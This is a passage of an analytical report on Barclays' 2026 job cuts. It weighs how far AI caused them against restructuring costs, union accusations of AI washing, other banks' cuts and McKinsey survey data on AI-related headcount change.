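Some of the savings from job cuts probably pay for AI, since Venkatakrishnan said in February that the extra investment would speed up the group's adoption of digital technology and AI.

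Barclays also had reason to show investors quick results. RTÉ reported that analysts at Citi called the February results and targets somewhat muted. Two days before the October announcement, Norman (2026) wrote in *Barclays set for investment bank boost as overhaul in focus* that Venkatakrishnan would come under pressure to show progress. Neither is evidence that investors objected to how much the bank was spending on restructuring, and some may well have wanted it to spend more.

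### The cost of restructuring

Barclays' restructuring bill for 2026 is probably about £600m. Roughly £500m of this is for structural cost actions in the second half, which leaves £100m for the first. If first-half spending instead matched the average pace of 2025, the total would be nearer £640m.

Either figure is more than double the £285m Barclays spent in 2025. Cross said on Barclays' February call that this sum was near the top of the £200m to £300m range the bank had given investors for the year. If the bank had originally budgeted a similar amount for 2026, its restructuring costs roughly doubled during the year.

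Dividing £500m by the 4,000 job cuts planned for the second half gives £125,000 a job. This probably overestimates redundancy costs, because structural cost actions can include other things, such as closing offices. But even at £125,000, the bank would recover the cost of cutting a job that costs £100,000 a year in 15 months. It takes most of the cost in 2026 and gets most of the benefit from 2027 onwards.

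The strong first half mattered because Barclays might have had to delay the job cuts in a weaker year. An extra £300m of restructuring costs would reduce the 2026 return on tangible equity by about 0.4 percentage points. Barclays had promised more than 12%, and analysts were forecasting 12.5%, according to 杨. The bank could therefore probably afford the extra spending without missing its target, though analysts may already have allowed for some of it after the July call.

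### Savings of £220,000 a job

If the whole £1.1bn came from the 5,000 job cuts, each cut would save £220,000 a year. That is about twice what the average Barclays employee costs.

The table shows Barclays' published staff costs for 2025 divided by its 93,000 employees. "All pay" covers salaries, bonuses, pensions, social security and other benefits. "Total staff costs" also includes outsourcing, temporary staff and redundancy, so it overstates what an employee costs.

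| Costs included | Average per employee | Saving from 5,000 jobs | Share of £1.1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries only | £55,000 | £274m | 25% |
| All pay except bonuses | £77,000 | £386m | 35% |
| All pay | £99,000 | £497m | 45% |
| Total staff costs | £114,000 | £570m | 52% |

The best estimate is probably between the second and third rows. Investment bankers receive much of the bonus money, while the cuts fell mainly on operational and support staff. Some of these posts were in India, where pay is usually lower, but software developers in London can cost well over the average. A reasonable guess is that the 5,000 job cuts account for 35% to 45% of the £1.1bn, or roughly £400m to £500m.

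More than half of the savings would then come from elsewhere. Barclays could renegotiate supplier contracts, give up office space or switch off duplicate systems. In February, for example, Venkatakrishnan said the finance department was reducing the accounting platforms for its trading business from 11 to 3, which means fewer manual checks between them. Some of the remaining savings could also come from further job cuts during 2027, which the 5,000 figure does not include.

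Barclays' spending on outsourcing rose by 34% in 2025, to £929m. If the bank moves some of the 5,000 jobs to outside suppliers, it will save less than the employees' pay because it will have to pay the suppliers.

When developers build software that Barclays will use for years, accounting rules let the bank treat their pay as part of the cost of an asset and spread the expense over the software's life. Barclays did this with £834m of pay in 2025, which is not in the table. Cutting one of these developers saves cash at once but lowers reported costs only gradually.

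The gap also weakens the earlier estimate that AI accounts for fewer than 2,500 of the job cuts, because that estimate assumed jobs fell in proportion to efficiency gains. Suppose job cuts produce £450m of the £1.1bn in savings, and AI is responsible for £300m of that £450m but no other savings. AI would then account for 27% of the total savings and two-thirds of the job cuts. This is an extreme case, but AI could cause a large share of the job losses while producing a small share of the savings, because other savings, such as cheaper contracts, remove few of the bank's own jobs.

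### Why total costs may not fall

Barclays counts its savings gross, without subtracting cost increases elsewhere, so its total costs can rise even when it meets its savings targets. In 2025 it saved £0.7bn, but its total operating expenses still rose by £1bn, to £17.7bn.

Nearly half of the £1bn increase came from Tesco Bank, which Barclays had owned for only the last two months of 2024. Barclays also set aside £235m to compensate customers over car loans. Inflation, business growth and new investment added more.

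The plan for 2026 to 2028 works in much the same way. Cross expected the £2bn of savings to more than cover inflation and the cost of growth, but she expected annual investment costs to be about £0.8bn higher by 2028. A large part of that increase was for Best Egg, an American online lender that Barclays was buying. She expected total costs to be broadly stable after 2026.

Barclays can reach its cost-to-income target with flat costs if its income grows. It forecast income of about £31bn in 2026. If a "high 50s" ratio means 58%, costs that year would be £18.0bn. Growth of 5% a year from 2025 would bring income to £33.7bn in 2028, and a ratio of 53% would then allow costs of £17.9bn, almost the same as in 2026.

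This makes it hard to judge the programme from the published accounts. Barclays could cut all 5,000 jobs and make the £1.1bn of savings, yet its total costs might not fall in 2027 if it spent the money on software, acquisitions and pay rises for the remaining staff.

### The 5,000 jobs cut in 2023

AI is unlikely to have caused many of the 2023 cuts, which were about the same size as those of 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a large bank would normally need more than a year to test such a tool, get it approved and reorganise departments around it. Banks already used older forms of AI, for example to detect fraud, but these were not new in 2023.

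Fortune briefly mentions the 2023 cuts alongside the £2bn savings plan but gives no reason for them, so it isn't possible to compare what Barclays said about the two rounds. The 2023 cuts show only that Barclays could cut 5,000 jobs in a year without the AI tools it had in 2026.

Barclays could probably have cut 5,000 jobs quite easily by not replacing everyone who left. If 8% of its 93,000 employees resigned or retired each year (an illustrative rate, not a Barclays figure), about 7,400 would leave, and the bank would need to replace only a third of them. Barclays also seems to have cut jobs routinely between the two rounds, since it spent £235m on redundancy and restructuring in 2024 and £199m in 2025.

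This is fairly good evidence that a cut of 5,000 jobs can be explained without AI, but weaker evidence about what happened in 2026. A bank tends to first cut the posts it can most easily do without, so a second round of the same size may be harder and depend more on new technology. The two rounds may also have had different causes. In 2023, Barclays might have merged departments and left vacancies open, whereas in 2026, by Cross's account, it was also cutting developers because AI had made staff more productive.

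### Whether AI made the cuts larger or quicker

Even if financial targets prompted the cuts, managers would still have needed a way to get the work done with fewer people. If AI gave them one in 2026, they might have cut more jobs than they otherwise would have, or cut them sooner.

AI was part of the plan from the start. In the February results announcement, Venkatakrishnan said Barclays would use "new technology, including AI, to improve efficiency". The bank may therefore have chosen its £2bn target partly because it expected AI to help, so the target and AI may not be fully separate causes of the job cuts. However, the previous three-year plan was also for £2bn, and Barclays made it in early 2024, when it had much less experience of AI. The similar totals suggest that, at least in February, AI hadn't greatly changed how much the bank thought it could save.

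Venkatakrishnan had already told investors in February that AI depended on modernised systems, so he did not invent the argument behind the "icing on the cake" line to soften the news of the job cuts. He added that Barclays could now deploy AI at scale because its cloud and data systems were in place, with 89% of its applications on the cloud, up from 75% two years earlier. If he was right, AI was becoming more useful to Barclays just as the bank decided to make larger cuts.

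The productivity figures he gave were modest. About 90% of staff used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and it had saved them more than a million hours in 2025, according to Barclays' transcript. That is about 15 minutes a week per user. A full-time employee works roughly 1,700 hours a year, so a million hours equals about 600 full-time jobs, or 12% of the 2026 cuts. But the figure covers only one of the more than 250 AI tools and models the bank was using, and AI tools improved a lot in 2026.

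The figure for developers was larger. Barclays had given 19,000 of them GitLab, a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, and Venkatakrishnan said this had made them 15% faster at implementing code. Developers also spend time on design, meetings and fixing faults, so the saving would be much smaller than the roughly 2,500 developers the bank could have done without if the gain had applied to all their work. GitLab includes AI features but is useful without them, and Venkatakrishnan did not say how much of the gain came from AI.

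The best evidence that something changed during 2026 is the jump in the savings forecast for 2027 and in restructuring costs. AI could explain both increases, but so could the strong first-half profit, which is the explanation management gave in July. Both explanations could be true. The profit explains how Barclays could afford the redundancy payments, but not how it could manage without the staff. AI could explain that, as could the systems the bank had spent years renewing.

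If AI only made the cuts quicker, the share of cuts due to AI depends on the period measured. Suppose that without AI, Barclays would have cut 3,000 jobs in 2026 and 2,000 in 2027, and that AI allowed it to make all 5,000 cuts in 2026. AI would account for 2,000 of the cuts in 2026 but none of the total over the two years, though those 2,000 employees would still have lost up to a year's pay because of it.

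## How the union, analysts and the press read the remark

The trade union Unite accused Barclays of using AI as an excuse for the job cuts. The "icing on the cake" remark probably counts slightly against that accusation, because a company using AI as an excuse doesn't usually play down AI's role. Unite also complained that the bank should have retrained its staff, which is a stronger point and doesn't depend on the remark. Most of the press instead treated the cuts as a sign that AI had begun to replace bank workers.

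### Unite's accusation

Unite is a union for workers in banking and many other industries. On the day of the announcement, its general secretary, Sharon Graham, said Barclays was using AI "as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering ...", according to DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026). Her claim is close to an accusation of AI washing, which means crediting AI for job cuts made mainly for other reasons.

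Graham did not mention the icing line in her reported remarks, but critics used it against the bank that week, as Cameron noted. Combined with her accusation, it gives an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Barclays cites AI when it explains the cuts.
2. Its own chief executive says AI is not the main thing.
3. So AI is a pretext, and the real reason is something else, presumably profit.

The first premise is true, since Cross linked AI to the reduction in developers and the bank's slides also mentioned AI. The second matches Venkatakrishnan's words, but he more likely meant that AI has to come after the technology overhaul than that it removes fewer jobs. If so, the remark is weak evidence of what caused the cuts.

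Even if Venkatakrishnan had meant that AI removed few jobs, it wouldn't follow that AI was a pretext for the cuts. For that, Barclays would have to present AI as the main reason. Instead, he played down its role by calling it the icing on the cake and telling reporters that not all of the cuts were due to it. Both statements are what one would expect from a bank that sees AI as one cause among several.

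The argument is harder to dismiss if it is limited to developers, because Cross named only AI as the cause when she spoke about them. If Barclays cut those posts mainly to save money, or because it had finished renewing some of its systems, then AI was a pretext for that group, whatever the chief executive said about the other cuts. Outsiders can't check this without a figure for developers or details of their work.

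The 2023 job cuts also give the union some support. In November of that year, Unite said Barclays was cutting 900 jobs in Britain. Malay Mail (2023) reported that most were in back-office work such as compliance, finance and IT. A Barclays spokesperson said the bank was removing layers of management and improving its "technology and automation capabilities". Graham said the bank's aim was to "further boost its massive profits", according to Finextra's *Barclays to cut 900 UK jobs*.

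In 2023, Barclays was already cutting this type of job and attributing the cuts partly to technology. Three years later, both sides were saying much the same things, except that AI was now on the list of technologies. The bank therefore didn't need AI as an excuse, because it could have reused its earlier explanation, which did not mention AI.

"Excuse" can also mean a convenient opportunity. On this reading, AI does let Barclays do the work with fewer people, and the bank used that to cut jobs when it could have found its staff other work. The rest of Graham's statement fits this meaning better. She said that Unite accepted the need for new technology, and that employers should upgrade employees' skills "so that they remain employed as new technology changes the workplace". Retraining would be an odd remedy if AI were not changing the jobs.

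### Barclays' reply

In response to the complaint about retraining, Barclays told Newsweek that it had made several investments of the kind Graham wanted, including £150m "in our colleagues' future skills by 2030".

That is a modest sum for a bank of this size. Divided among the roughly 88,000 staff who would remain if the cuts were net of hiring, it comes to about £1,700 each, or about £430 a year if Barclays spends it over four years. The restructuring bill for 2026 alone was about four times the skills budget, so the bank was putting more money into changing the size of its workforce than into this skills programme. The comparison is a little unfair, since redundancy pay costs far more per person than training, and Barclays may have other training budgets.

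The reply also doesn't specify who will get the training. If Barclays spent the £150m only on the people in the 5,000 posts, it would come to £30,000 each, enough for a long course and some months of pay, but nothing in the reported reply suggests that it intends to do this. Most of the money will probably go to employees who keep their jobs, which is useful to them but doesn't answer Graham.

An earlier comment by a Barclays executive slightly strengthens the union's case. In April 2026 Vim Maru, who runs Barclays UK, compared AI to the introduction of cash machines, after which, he said, banks had redeployed staff rather than made them redundant. Ingham, who recalls the interview, describes Maru as cautious about what AI would mean for the workforce. Maru did not promise that Barclays would do the same this time, and the bank may yet redeploy some of the people whose posts it is cutting.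 Still, employees who heard the comparison had some reason to expect new jobs rather than redundancy.

Graham's description of the cuts as a "short-term, kneejerk approach" is only partly fair. Barclays had been renewing its systems for years and had published its latest savings plan in February. But it raised its restructuring budget during the year, so it seems to have decided on the size or speed of the 2026 cuts fairly late. After the announcement, Unite said it was in "urgent and frank" talks with the bank, 财联社 reported.

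### Reasons to play AI up or down

A bank can gain from exaggerating AI's part in job cuts, mainly by impressing investors. Merging two departments saves money once, but investors may expect AI to save more as the tools improve. Attributing redundancies to AI also lets a company claim to be ahead of its rivals, when it might otherwise have to admit that it overspent.

Barclays had some reason to want this effect, because management needed to convince investors that costs were under control. The bank's costs earlier in 2026 were higher than expected, and investors were still unhappy with its spending at the half-year results despite the new savings plan, according to media reports cited by 财联社.

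There is some evidence that other companies have engaged in AI washing. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics found the evidence that AI was disrupting work "patchy" and concluded that companies were attributing ordinary restructuring to AI. The finding was not specifically about Barclays, and AI tools have kept improving since.

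Rebecca Hinds, who heads a research institute at the software company Glean, told ITPro that executives often treat buying AI tools as permission to cut jobs before the tools have shown real productivity gains. She suggested that shareholder pressure may be one reason. These executives may sincerely but mistakenly expect AI to do the work, rather than be using it as an excuse. AI would then be a real cause of the cuts, even though it had not replaced anyone's work.

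Other audiences give a bank reasons to play AI down. Employees who think AI will take their jobs may look for new ones, or avoid the AI tools managers want them to use. Unions find it easier to organise against a visible threat. Ministers may ask whether a profitable bank that replaces people with software should pay more tax.

Bank taxes were under debate in October 2026. Ingham reported that the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, and the campaign group Positive Money had called for a windfall tax on banks in the months before the Budget. Venkatakrishnan had warned in September 2025 that higher taxes on banks would mean fewer jobs. That warning is less persuasive from a bank that is cutting 5% of its workforce anyway, especially if it says AI is the reason.

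Venkatakrishnan would probably have annoyed the union and the chancellor more if he had said that Barclays was cutting jobs to raise its return on tangible equity. "Years of investment in technology" may be the true explanation, and it is also about the least provocative one available, because it blames neither AI nor shareholders.

The remark is some evidence against AI washing, because he played AI down in a speech to investors and analysts, the audience most likely to reward him for exaggerating its role. It isn't strong evidence, because the bank was about to publish the speech and knew that staff and journalists would read it. He also had a reason to play AI down to investors in particular, as he wanted them to keep accepting the cost of renewing old systems. Cross credited AI in the same speech, without any such qualification.

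Barclays shares fell on the day, according to the headline of dpa-AFX's report, but this doesn't show that investors were unimpressed by AI. Profit had missed forecasts, and that alone could explain the fall.

### What evidence would settle it

Almost anything Barclays said about AI would have suited some audience, so readers can't tell from its motives whether the explanation was honest. Better evidence would come from inside the bank or from what it does next.

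The order of events would help most in judging whether AI led to the cuts. If a department had to cut 50 posts under a budget drawn up before it had any useful AI tools, AI was probably not the original reason. If managers first measured what the tools could do and then decided how many people they needed, Cross's explanation for the developers would be much more plausible. Some cases would fall in between, because managers can set a target hoping that AI will make it achievable.

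A second test is what happens to the work. Suppose Barclays cuts 500 developers and the rest produce as much software as before, without longer hours or outside contractors. That would fit the claim that AI made them more productive, but it would not prove it, since some of the 500 might have been maintaining systems that the bank had switched off. If the bank's spending on outside suppliers jumped instead, the work would have moved to those suppliers. Rehiring for the same roles within a year or two, perhaps in a cheaper country, would also suggest that the claim about AI was an excuse or a mistake.

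Unite may see some of this evidence before anyone else outside the bank. British law requires an employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days to give employee representatives its reasons in writing. Reasons for cutting a particular team are harder to keep vague than a line in a results speech. If the documents cite merged teams and closed systems and hardly mention AI, they would support Graham's accusation only if Barclays were giving AI more prominence in public. If they cite AI repeatedly, that would suggest the icing remark understated AI's part in the cuts.

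### Carsten Maple and the analysts

Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Newsweek that the announcement was significant and indicated that investment in AI "is beginning to influence employment decisions in banking". But Maple thought it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because Barclays was also cutting costs and modernising its technology.

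Maple's comment is sensible but doesn't narrow things down much, because Barclays' own statements had already ruled out 0 and 5,000. Maple gave no estimate, and there is no sign that the professor had information from inside the bank. The most useful part is "beginning to influence", which suggests a fairly early stage and fits Venkatakrishnan's comment that AI might matter more later.

Earlier discussion had mostly been about AI replacing routine and entry-level work, but Maple said specialist work such as software development was increasingly being automated too. Cross's remark about developers is an example. It suggests that which jobs are cut may matter more than the 5% figure. Banks have been cutting cashiers for decades, but cutting developers during a technology overhaul is newer.

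No investment analyst seems to have commented publicly on the icing remark. The closest thing is a forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which warned in late 2025 that AI could put more than 200,000 European banking jobs at risk over five years, Cameron reported. If that is roughly right, one would expect cuts like those at Barclays. But an industry-wide forecast can't show why one bank made its cuts, and jobs at risk may not be lost. Morgan Stanley also surveyed companies that had used AI for at least a year and found a net job loss of 8% in Britain, according to ITPro. The survey covered five industries, none of them banking.

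Bill Borden, Microsoft's global head of financial services, predicted that AI would eliminate a layer of repetitive, manual work in banks but could also create new roles. Koopman (2026), in *Microsoft boss says AI will reshape banking jobs*, reported his comments alongside the Barclays news, but Borden made them the day before the announcement and was not responding to it. Microsoft sells AI tools to banks, including the Copilot assistant that most Barclays staff use, so Borden has an interest in making AI sound both powerful and good for workers.

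### The press and the "AI job squeeze"

In the report published by Business Standard, Reuters called the cuts to support roles such as developers "one of the clearest signs yet from a big bank" of AI enabling companies to employ fewer people. "Enabling" is a more careful word than "causing". The description is reasonable for the developers but weaker for support functions in general.

Cameron strengthened the link between AI and the cuts. Cross had said "including fewer developers", but Cameron wrote that 60% of the cuts would concern support functions, "meaning" fewer developers. A reader could easily conclude that AI was behind 3,000 job cuts.

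Mawson listed Barclays among companies that had announced job cuts as they expanded their use of AI. The list mixes different cases. British American Tobacco planned to eliminate 5,500 jobs and outsource another 3,500 in what Mawson describes as an AI-driven overhaul, though people would still do the outsourced jobs. Goldman Sachs had flagged slower hiring and a limited reduction in roles without giving a number.

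Norman offered the most ambitious interpretation on 3 November, writing in City AM that the cuts at Barclays and NatWest signalled the start of an AI squeeze on banking jobs. He based this partly on a change in Venkatakrishnan's tone. In May, Venkatakrishnan had said the "fundamental impact" of AI was coming but that he didn't quite see it "yet". By autumn, Norman argued, the banks' results suggested that AI had already begun to reduce staff numbers.

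The change was smaller than this suggests. In October Venkatakrishnan still put much of AI's importance in the future, and calling AI the icing is close to saying that its fundamental impact hasn't arrived. The number of jobs Barclays was cutting and the money it was spending to do so had changed more clearly.

Norman also reported that Venkatakrishnan said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains". If so, he named AI as the main cause, and the union's second premise is false. But Norman probably made a mistake, because in the Guardian's longer quotation Venkatakrishnan credits the bulk of the gains to other causes. The icing line also comes almost immediately afterwards in Norman's article, and it would be a very strange way to describe the source of most of the gains.

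The squeeze may still be real. Cross said AI was reducing the need for developers, and other banks were announcing cuts linked to AI, though NatWest is a weak second example.

### How other banks explained their cuts

NatWest had cut 1,400 jobs by its third-quarter results, 1,000 of them in the latest quarter. Norman reported that around a quarter of the cuts came from selling Mentor, a consultancy service. Staff usually move to the buyer when a business is sold, so most of those jobs probably still exist. If Norman's figure refers to all 1,400 cuts, about 1,050 had other causes. AI may have contributed to those, but Norman gives a figure only for the Mentor sale, which had nothing to do with AI.

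| Bank | Job cuts | Period | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | About 5,000 | 2026 | Technology investment, a simpler organisation and AI | Its executives, on the record |
| Standard Chartered | More than 7,000 in corporate functions | By 2030 | Greater use of AI and automation | The bank, as summarised by journalists |
| HSBC | Possibly hundreds in UK wealth management | Not reported | Using AI to serve wealthy clients more efficiently | Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plans |
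| NatWest | 1,400 | 2026, up to the third-quarter results | Partly the sale of a business | The bank |

The HSBC plans are the least certain. According to Cameron, Bloomberg reported that the bank would cut roughly half of the management and specialist positions in its UK wealth division and 70% of its financial advisers. Koopman said the total could be hundreds of roles. 财联社 mentions that HSBC was reportedly considering cutting up to 20,000 jobs across the group over several years. If the wealth plan goes ahead as described, it would be a clearer case of AI replacing staff than anything Barclays has announced, because Bloomberg linked AI to a particular service and group of employees.

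Mawson dates Standard Chartered's announcement of its cuts to May 2026, while Cameron, writing on 23 October, says it came "only a month" before the Barclays news, which would mean September. May is more likely because Mawson names the month and says British American Tobacco followed in June, whereas Cameron makes only a passing comparison. Standard Chartered could also have repeated the plan in September, which would explain the difference.

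Reports also differ on the size of Standard Chartered's plan. Koopman gives almost 8,000 back-office jobs, and 财联社 gives more than 15% of corporate-function roles. The figures are compatible if the bank has around 50,000 people in those functions, since 15% of that is 7,500. The bank may have announced only the percentage and left journalists to work out the number.

Standard Chartered's explanation also differs from Barclays' because the bank has until 2030 to make its cuts, so it can count on AI tools that don't work well yet or don't exist. Cutting 7,000 jobs between May 2026 and the end of 2030 would average about 1,500 a year, and the bank might manage many of those cuts by not replacing people who leave. Barclays planned to finish within ten weeks of its announcement, so it could only hand work to AI tools it already had. That makes Barclays' claims about AI easier to test and gives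 it more reason to keep them modest.

The comparison with Standard Chartered also bears on Unite's accusation. If May is the right date, Standard Chartered tied a larger round of cuts to AI five months before Barclays announced its own. Barclays could have done the same if it had wanted to blame AI for all 5,000 job cuts.

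## McKinsey's finding that AI job losses fell short of expectations

In September 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that far fewer people had seen AI shrink their organisation's workforce than had predicted it a year earlier. One article about the Barclays cuts called this a "reality check". The finding is fairly good evidence that managers overestimated how soon AI would change their workforces. It has little bearing on Barclays, because the bank planned most of its 2026 cuts for after McKinsey's survey closed.

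### The figures

McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, a short web page with one chart, compares two rounds of the company's yearly survey on how organisations use AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. But 39% of the 2026 respondents expected AI to reduce headcount in the year ahead.

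The chart comes from a longer report dated 25 August. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) splits the answers by the size of the change. The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Effect of AI on the number of employees | Forecast in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut of more than 20% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Cut of 11% to 20% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
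| Cut of 3% to 10% | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| **All cuts** | **32%** | **14%** | **39%** |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| All increases | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

Forecasts of staff growth also fell short, which McKinsey's headline leaves out. In 2025, 13% of respondents expected AI to add staff, and a year later 8% said it had. Counting both cuts and increases, 45% expected AI to change their headcount noticeably, and about 22% reported that it did. Managers seem to have overestimated how quickly AI would change their organisations in general, including through job losses.

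### Who answered, and what counted as a cut

The 2025 survey ran from 25 June to 29 July and had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. The 2026 survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. McKinsey asked the headcount questions only of respondents whose organisations regularly used AI in at least one department or function, which left 1,753 in 2025 and 1,521 in 2026. The 14% is therefore a share of respondents at organisations that regularly use AI.

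Among the roughly 1,490 respondents in 2026 who used AI in their own work, 44% held top executive posts and only 13% had no management role. Senior respondents are more likely to know how their organisation's headcount has changed, but they may also have approved the AI spending they were judging.

McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. If a country produces a quarter of the world's output, its respondents' answers count for about a quarter of the result, however many reply. McKinsey does not describe a similar weighting for employer size.

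The survey counted a change as a cut or an increase only if it was at least 3% of the workforce, so "little or no change" can include many lost jobs. At Barclays, 3% is about 2,800 people. McKinsey itself cut about 200 technology jobs in November 2025 while automating some positions, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Cuts About 200 Tech Jobs, Shifts More Roles to AI* (2025). That would be 3% of a firm with about 6,700 employees, and McKinsey is several times larger. Someone at McKinsey answering the survey accurately would have reported those cuts alone as little or no change.

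The wording also affects which declines count. The chart's heading refers to changes in headcount "as a result of AI", whereas Tinkoff and colleagues write in the text that AI "contributed to" a decline. If an organisation cut 5% of its staff and AI was responsible for one percentage point of that, AI's effect under the chart's wording was 1%, which is too small to count, but under the looser wording AI contributed to a 5% decline, which does count. Under either wording, respondents had to work out AI's share for themselves, and some probably guessed.

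Only 552 people, about a third of the 2026 sample, had also answered in 2025, so the fall from 32% to 14% could in principle have come from a change in who replied. Tinkoff and colleagues checked the 552 separately and report the same pattern, although they don't give the figures. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because in random samples of this size it would typically move each percentage by about two points, and the gap is 18. However, the respondents were not a random sample of the world's managers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

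The dates also don't quite match. McKinsey asked about the past year about nine to eleven months after respondents made their forecasts, so a company that planned to cut jobs by July 2026 might still have had a few weeks left. That could have lowered the 14% slightly, but it probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

### Shares of respondents and shares of jobs

McKinsey's percentages are shares of survey respondents, who reported on their organisations. They don't measure how many jobs AI removed, which also depends on how large those organisations were and what share of their jobs they cut.

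In a hypothetical group of 100 organisations, 20 have 50,000 employees each and 80 have 500 each, for a total of 1,040,000 employees. Suppose 14 of the organisations cut jobs because of AI. If all 14 are small and each cuts 4% of its staff, they cut 280 jobs, or about 0.03% of the total. If all 14 are large and each cuts 10%, they cut 70,000 jobs, or nearly 7%. A survey with one respondent from each organisation would report 14% in both cases.

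Many companies can plan AI-related job cuts even when the total number of jobs lost is small. Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of American finance chiefs in one survey planned some AI-related cuts, but the researchers estimated that these would amount to only 0.4% of jobs.

The size bands in McKinsey's survey allow a very rough estimate of the average cut. If cuts averaged 6.5% in the lowest band, 15.5% in the middle band and 25% in the top band, AI-related cuts came to about 1.6% of staff at the average respondent's organisation. The same method gives 3.5% for the 2025 forecasts. But this average gives a firm of 50 people the same weight as a bank of 93,000, and leaves out AI-related hiring and any cuts below 3%.

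Employer size probably matters here. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky et al., 2025) reports that respondents at larger organisations were more likely to expect AI to reduce their workforce. If larger organisations were also more likely to make such cuts, more than 14% of employees would have worked at organisations where AI had reduced the workforce.

### What a missed forecast does and doesn't imply

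The forecasts in McKinsey's headline were respondents' guesses about their own organisations, not predictions by economists or AI companies, and McKinsey had not endorsed them. Commenting on the 2025 results, Lareina Yee, a senior partner at the firm, wrote that it was "not yet clear" how AI would affect the number of jobs.

Job losses can fall short of a forecast and still be large. McKinsey could have used the same headline if 90% of respondents had expected cuts and 40% had reported them. The 14% who did report cuts is not obviously a small share, since each of them reported that AI had removed at least 3% of their organisation's jobs in a year.

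Some of the cuts that respondents expected by mid-2026 may instead come in 2027. Respondents' organisations were still expanding their use of AI. The share of large organisations using AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) beyond the trial stage rose from 27% to 40% between the two rounds. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the report's authors, comments that adoption tends to move more slowly than the technology because organisations can absorb only so much change.

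Managers may simply be in the habit of expecting more change next year than they get. There was already a hint of this in 2025, when Singla and colleagues also asked about individual functions, such as IT or human resources. In the median function, 17% of respondents said AI had reduced staff over the past year, but 30% expected it to do so in the next. Bank executives also tend to say that job cuts from AI will come later. City AM's *From mild to wild* quotes Jamie Dimon of JP Morgan saying that AI "will reduce jobs down the road", and suggests that this kind of answer may be a PR strategy.

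Job losses may continue even if respondents habitually overestimate them. If the 39% who expect cuts is too high by the same proportion as the 32% was, about 17% of respondents will report cuts in 2027, which is still more than 14%. A single year's error is weak evidence for this adjustment, but McKinsey's figures give no reason to expect a fall.

The survey may also miss jobs that organisations never created, because a manager whose headcount stayed level would probably report no change even if AI had replaced planned hires. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* provides some evidence of such lost hiring in Britain, where online job adverts fell by 38% between spring 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, and by 21% in those with low exposure. AI can't explain the whole difference, because the period starts about six months before ChatGPT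 came out, when technology companies were still hiring heavily after the pandemic. Still, McKinsey thinks some employers held back from hiring because they expected AI to make staff more productive later.

McKinsey also does not expect automation's long-run effects to be small. In the same month as the chart, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimated that roughly 11 million American workers (range 6 million to 16 million) in shrinking occupations may need to move to new ones. The occupations they expect to shrink include office and administrative support, which is a large part of bank work. They also think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

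### McKinsey's interest in the result

McKinsey sells advice on using AI. It announced that it had formed a joint group with Google Cloud to help companies transform themselves with the technology. Dan Tinkoff and Lieven Van der Veken, who helped write the 2026 survey report, are global leaders of QuantumBlack, the firm's AI arm.

This interest could push the headcount figures either way. Low job losses make AI easier to sell to nervous employees and governments, while high ones would suggest to a chief executive that rivals are already saving money. The interest is easier to see in the accompanying advice. Tinkoff and colleagues report that only 37% of respondents attribute any operating profit to AI, and conclude that the organisations likely to benefit are those that "transform their businesses, not just adopt AI tools". That may well be right, but McKinsey sells help with such transformations,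 so there is more reason to be wary of this conclusion than of the 14% figure.

McKinsey has also worked for Barclays, so it is not a complete outsider when someone uses its data to put the bank's 2026 job cuts in perspective. *Barclays engages McKinsey to help optimise investment banking division* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that by June 2025 the consultants had spent six months examining the investment bank for duplicated work and tasks to automate. eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee* adds that they were looking at how the bank takes on new clients and checks their identity, and that Barclays executives would decide what to carry out. There is no sign that this project affected the survey or led to the job cuts.

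### ITWeb's "Reality check"

That use of the data comes from Mawson, whose article appeared on the South African technology site ITWeb the day after the Barclays announcement. Mawson covers Barclays first, then cuts at other companies and several counts of layoffs, and then gives McKinsey's figures under the subheading "Reality check". The article's summary line also pairs the bank's expected savings with McKinsey's finding.

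The subheading comes straight after the layoff counts, so it reads most naturally as a caution about those counts. Mawson does not say that the survey supports the "icing on the cake" remark, but a reader could easily think it does because the remark is in the article's headline. The caption on ITWeb's version of the chart says that almost 40% of "companies" expect AI to reduce headcount, but the figure is a share of respondents.

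No other outlet appears to have paired the Barclays cuts with McKinsey's finding. Cameron, writing for Newsweek on the same day, reported the cuts alongside a count of American layoff announcements and concluded nearly the opposite, that AI was becoming a threat to jobs across the economy.

### From the survey to the remark

The Barclays remark and the McKinsey survey invite the argument that AI plays a smaller part in job losses than people had feared. Barclays' chief executive, who was in a good position to know why the bank was cutting 5,000 jobs, said AI was only the icing on the cake. In the survey, which covered about 100 countries, fewer than half as many people reported AI-related cuts as had predicted them. The two sources are independent and very different in kind, yet both seem to support the argument.

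The agreement between Venkatakrishnan's remark and McKinsey's finding means little, because the two are probably about different things. Venkatakrishnan most likely meant that a bank has to renew its systems before it adds AI, while McKinsey measured how many respondents had seen a cut of a certain size. AI could be a minor cause of the cuts at Barclays and a major one at thousands of other companies, or the reverse. A single company also can't do much to confirm a survey, since it would be easy to find a bank whose chief executive played down AI whether it had reduced headcount at 5% of organisations or at 50%.

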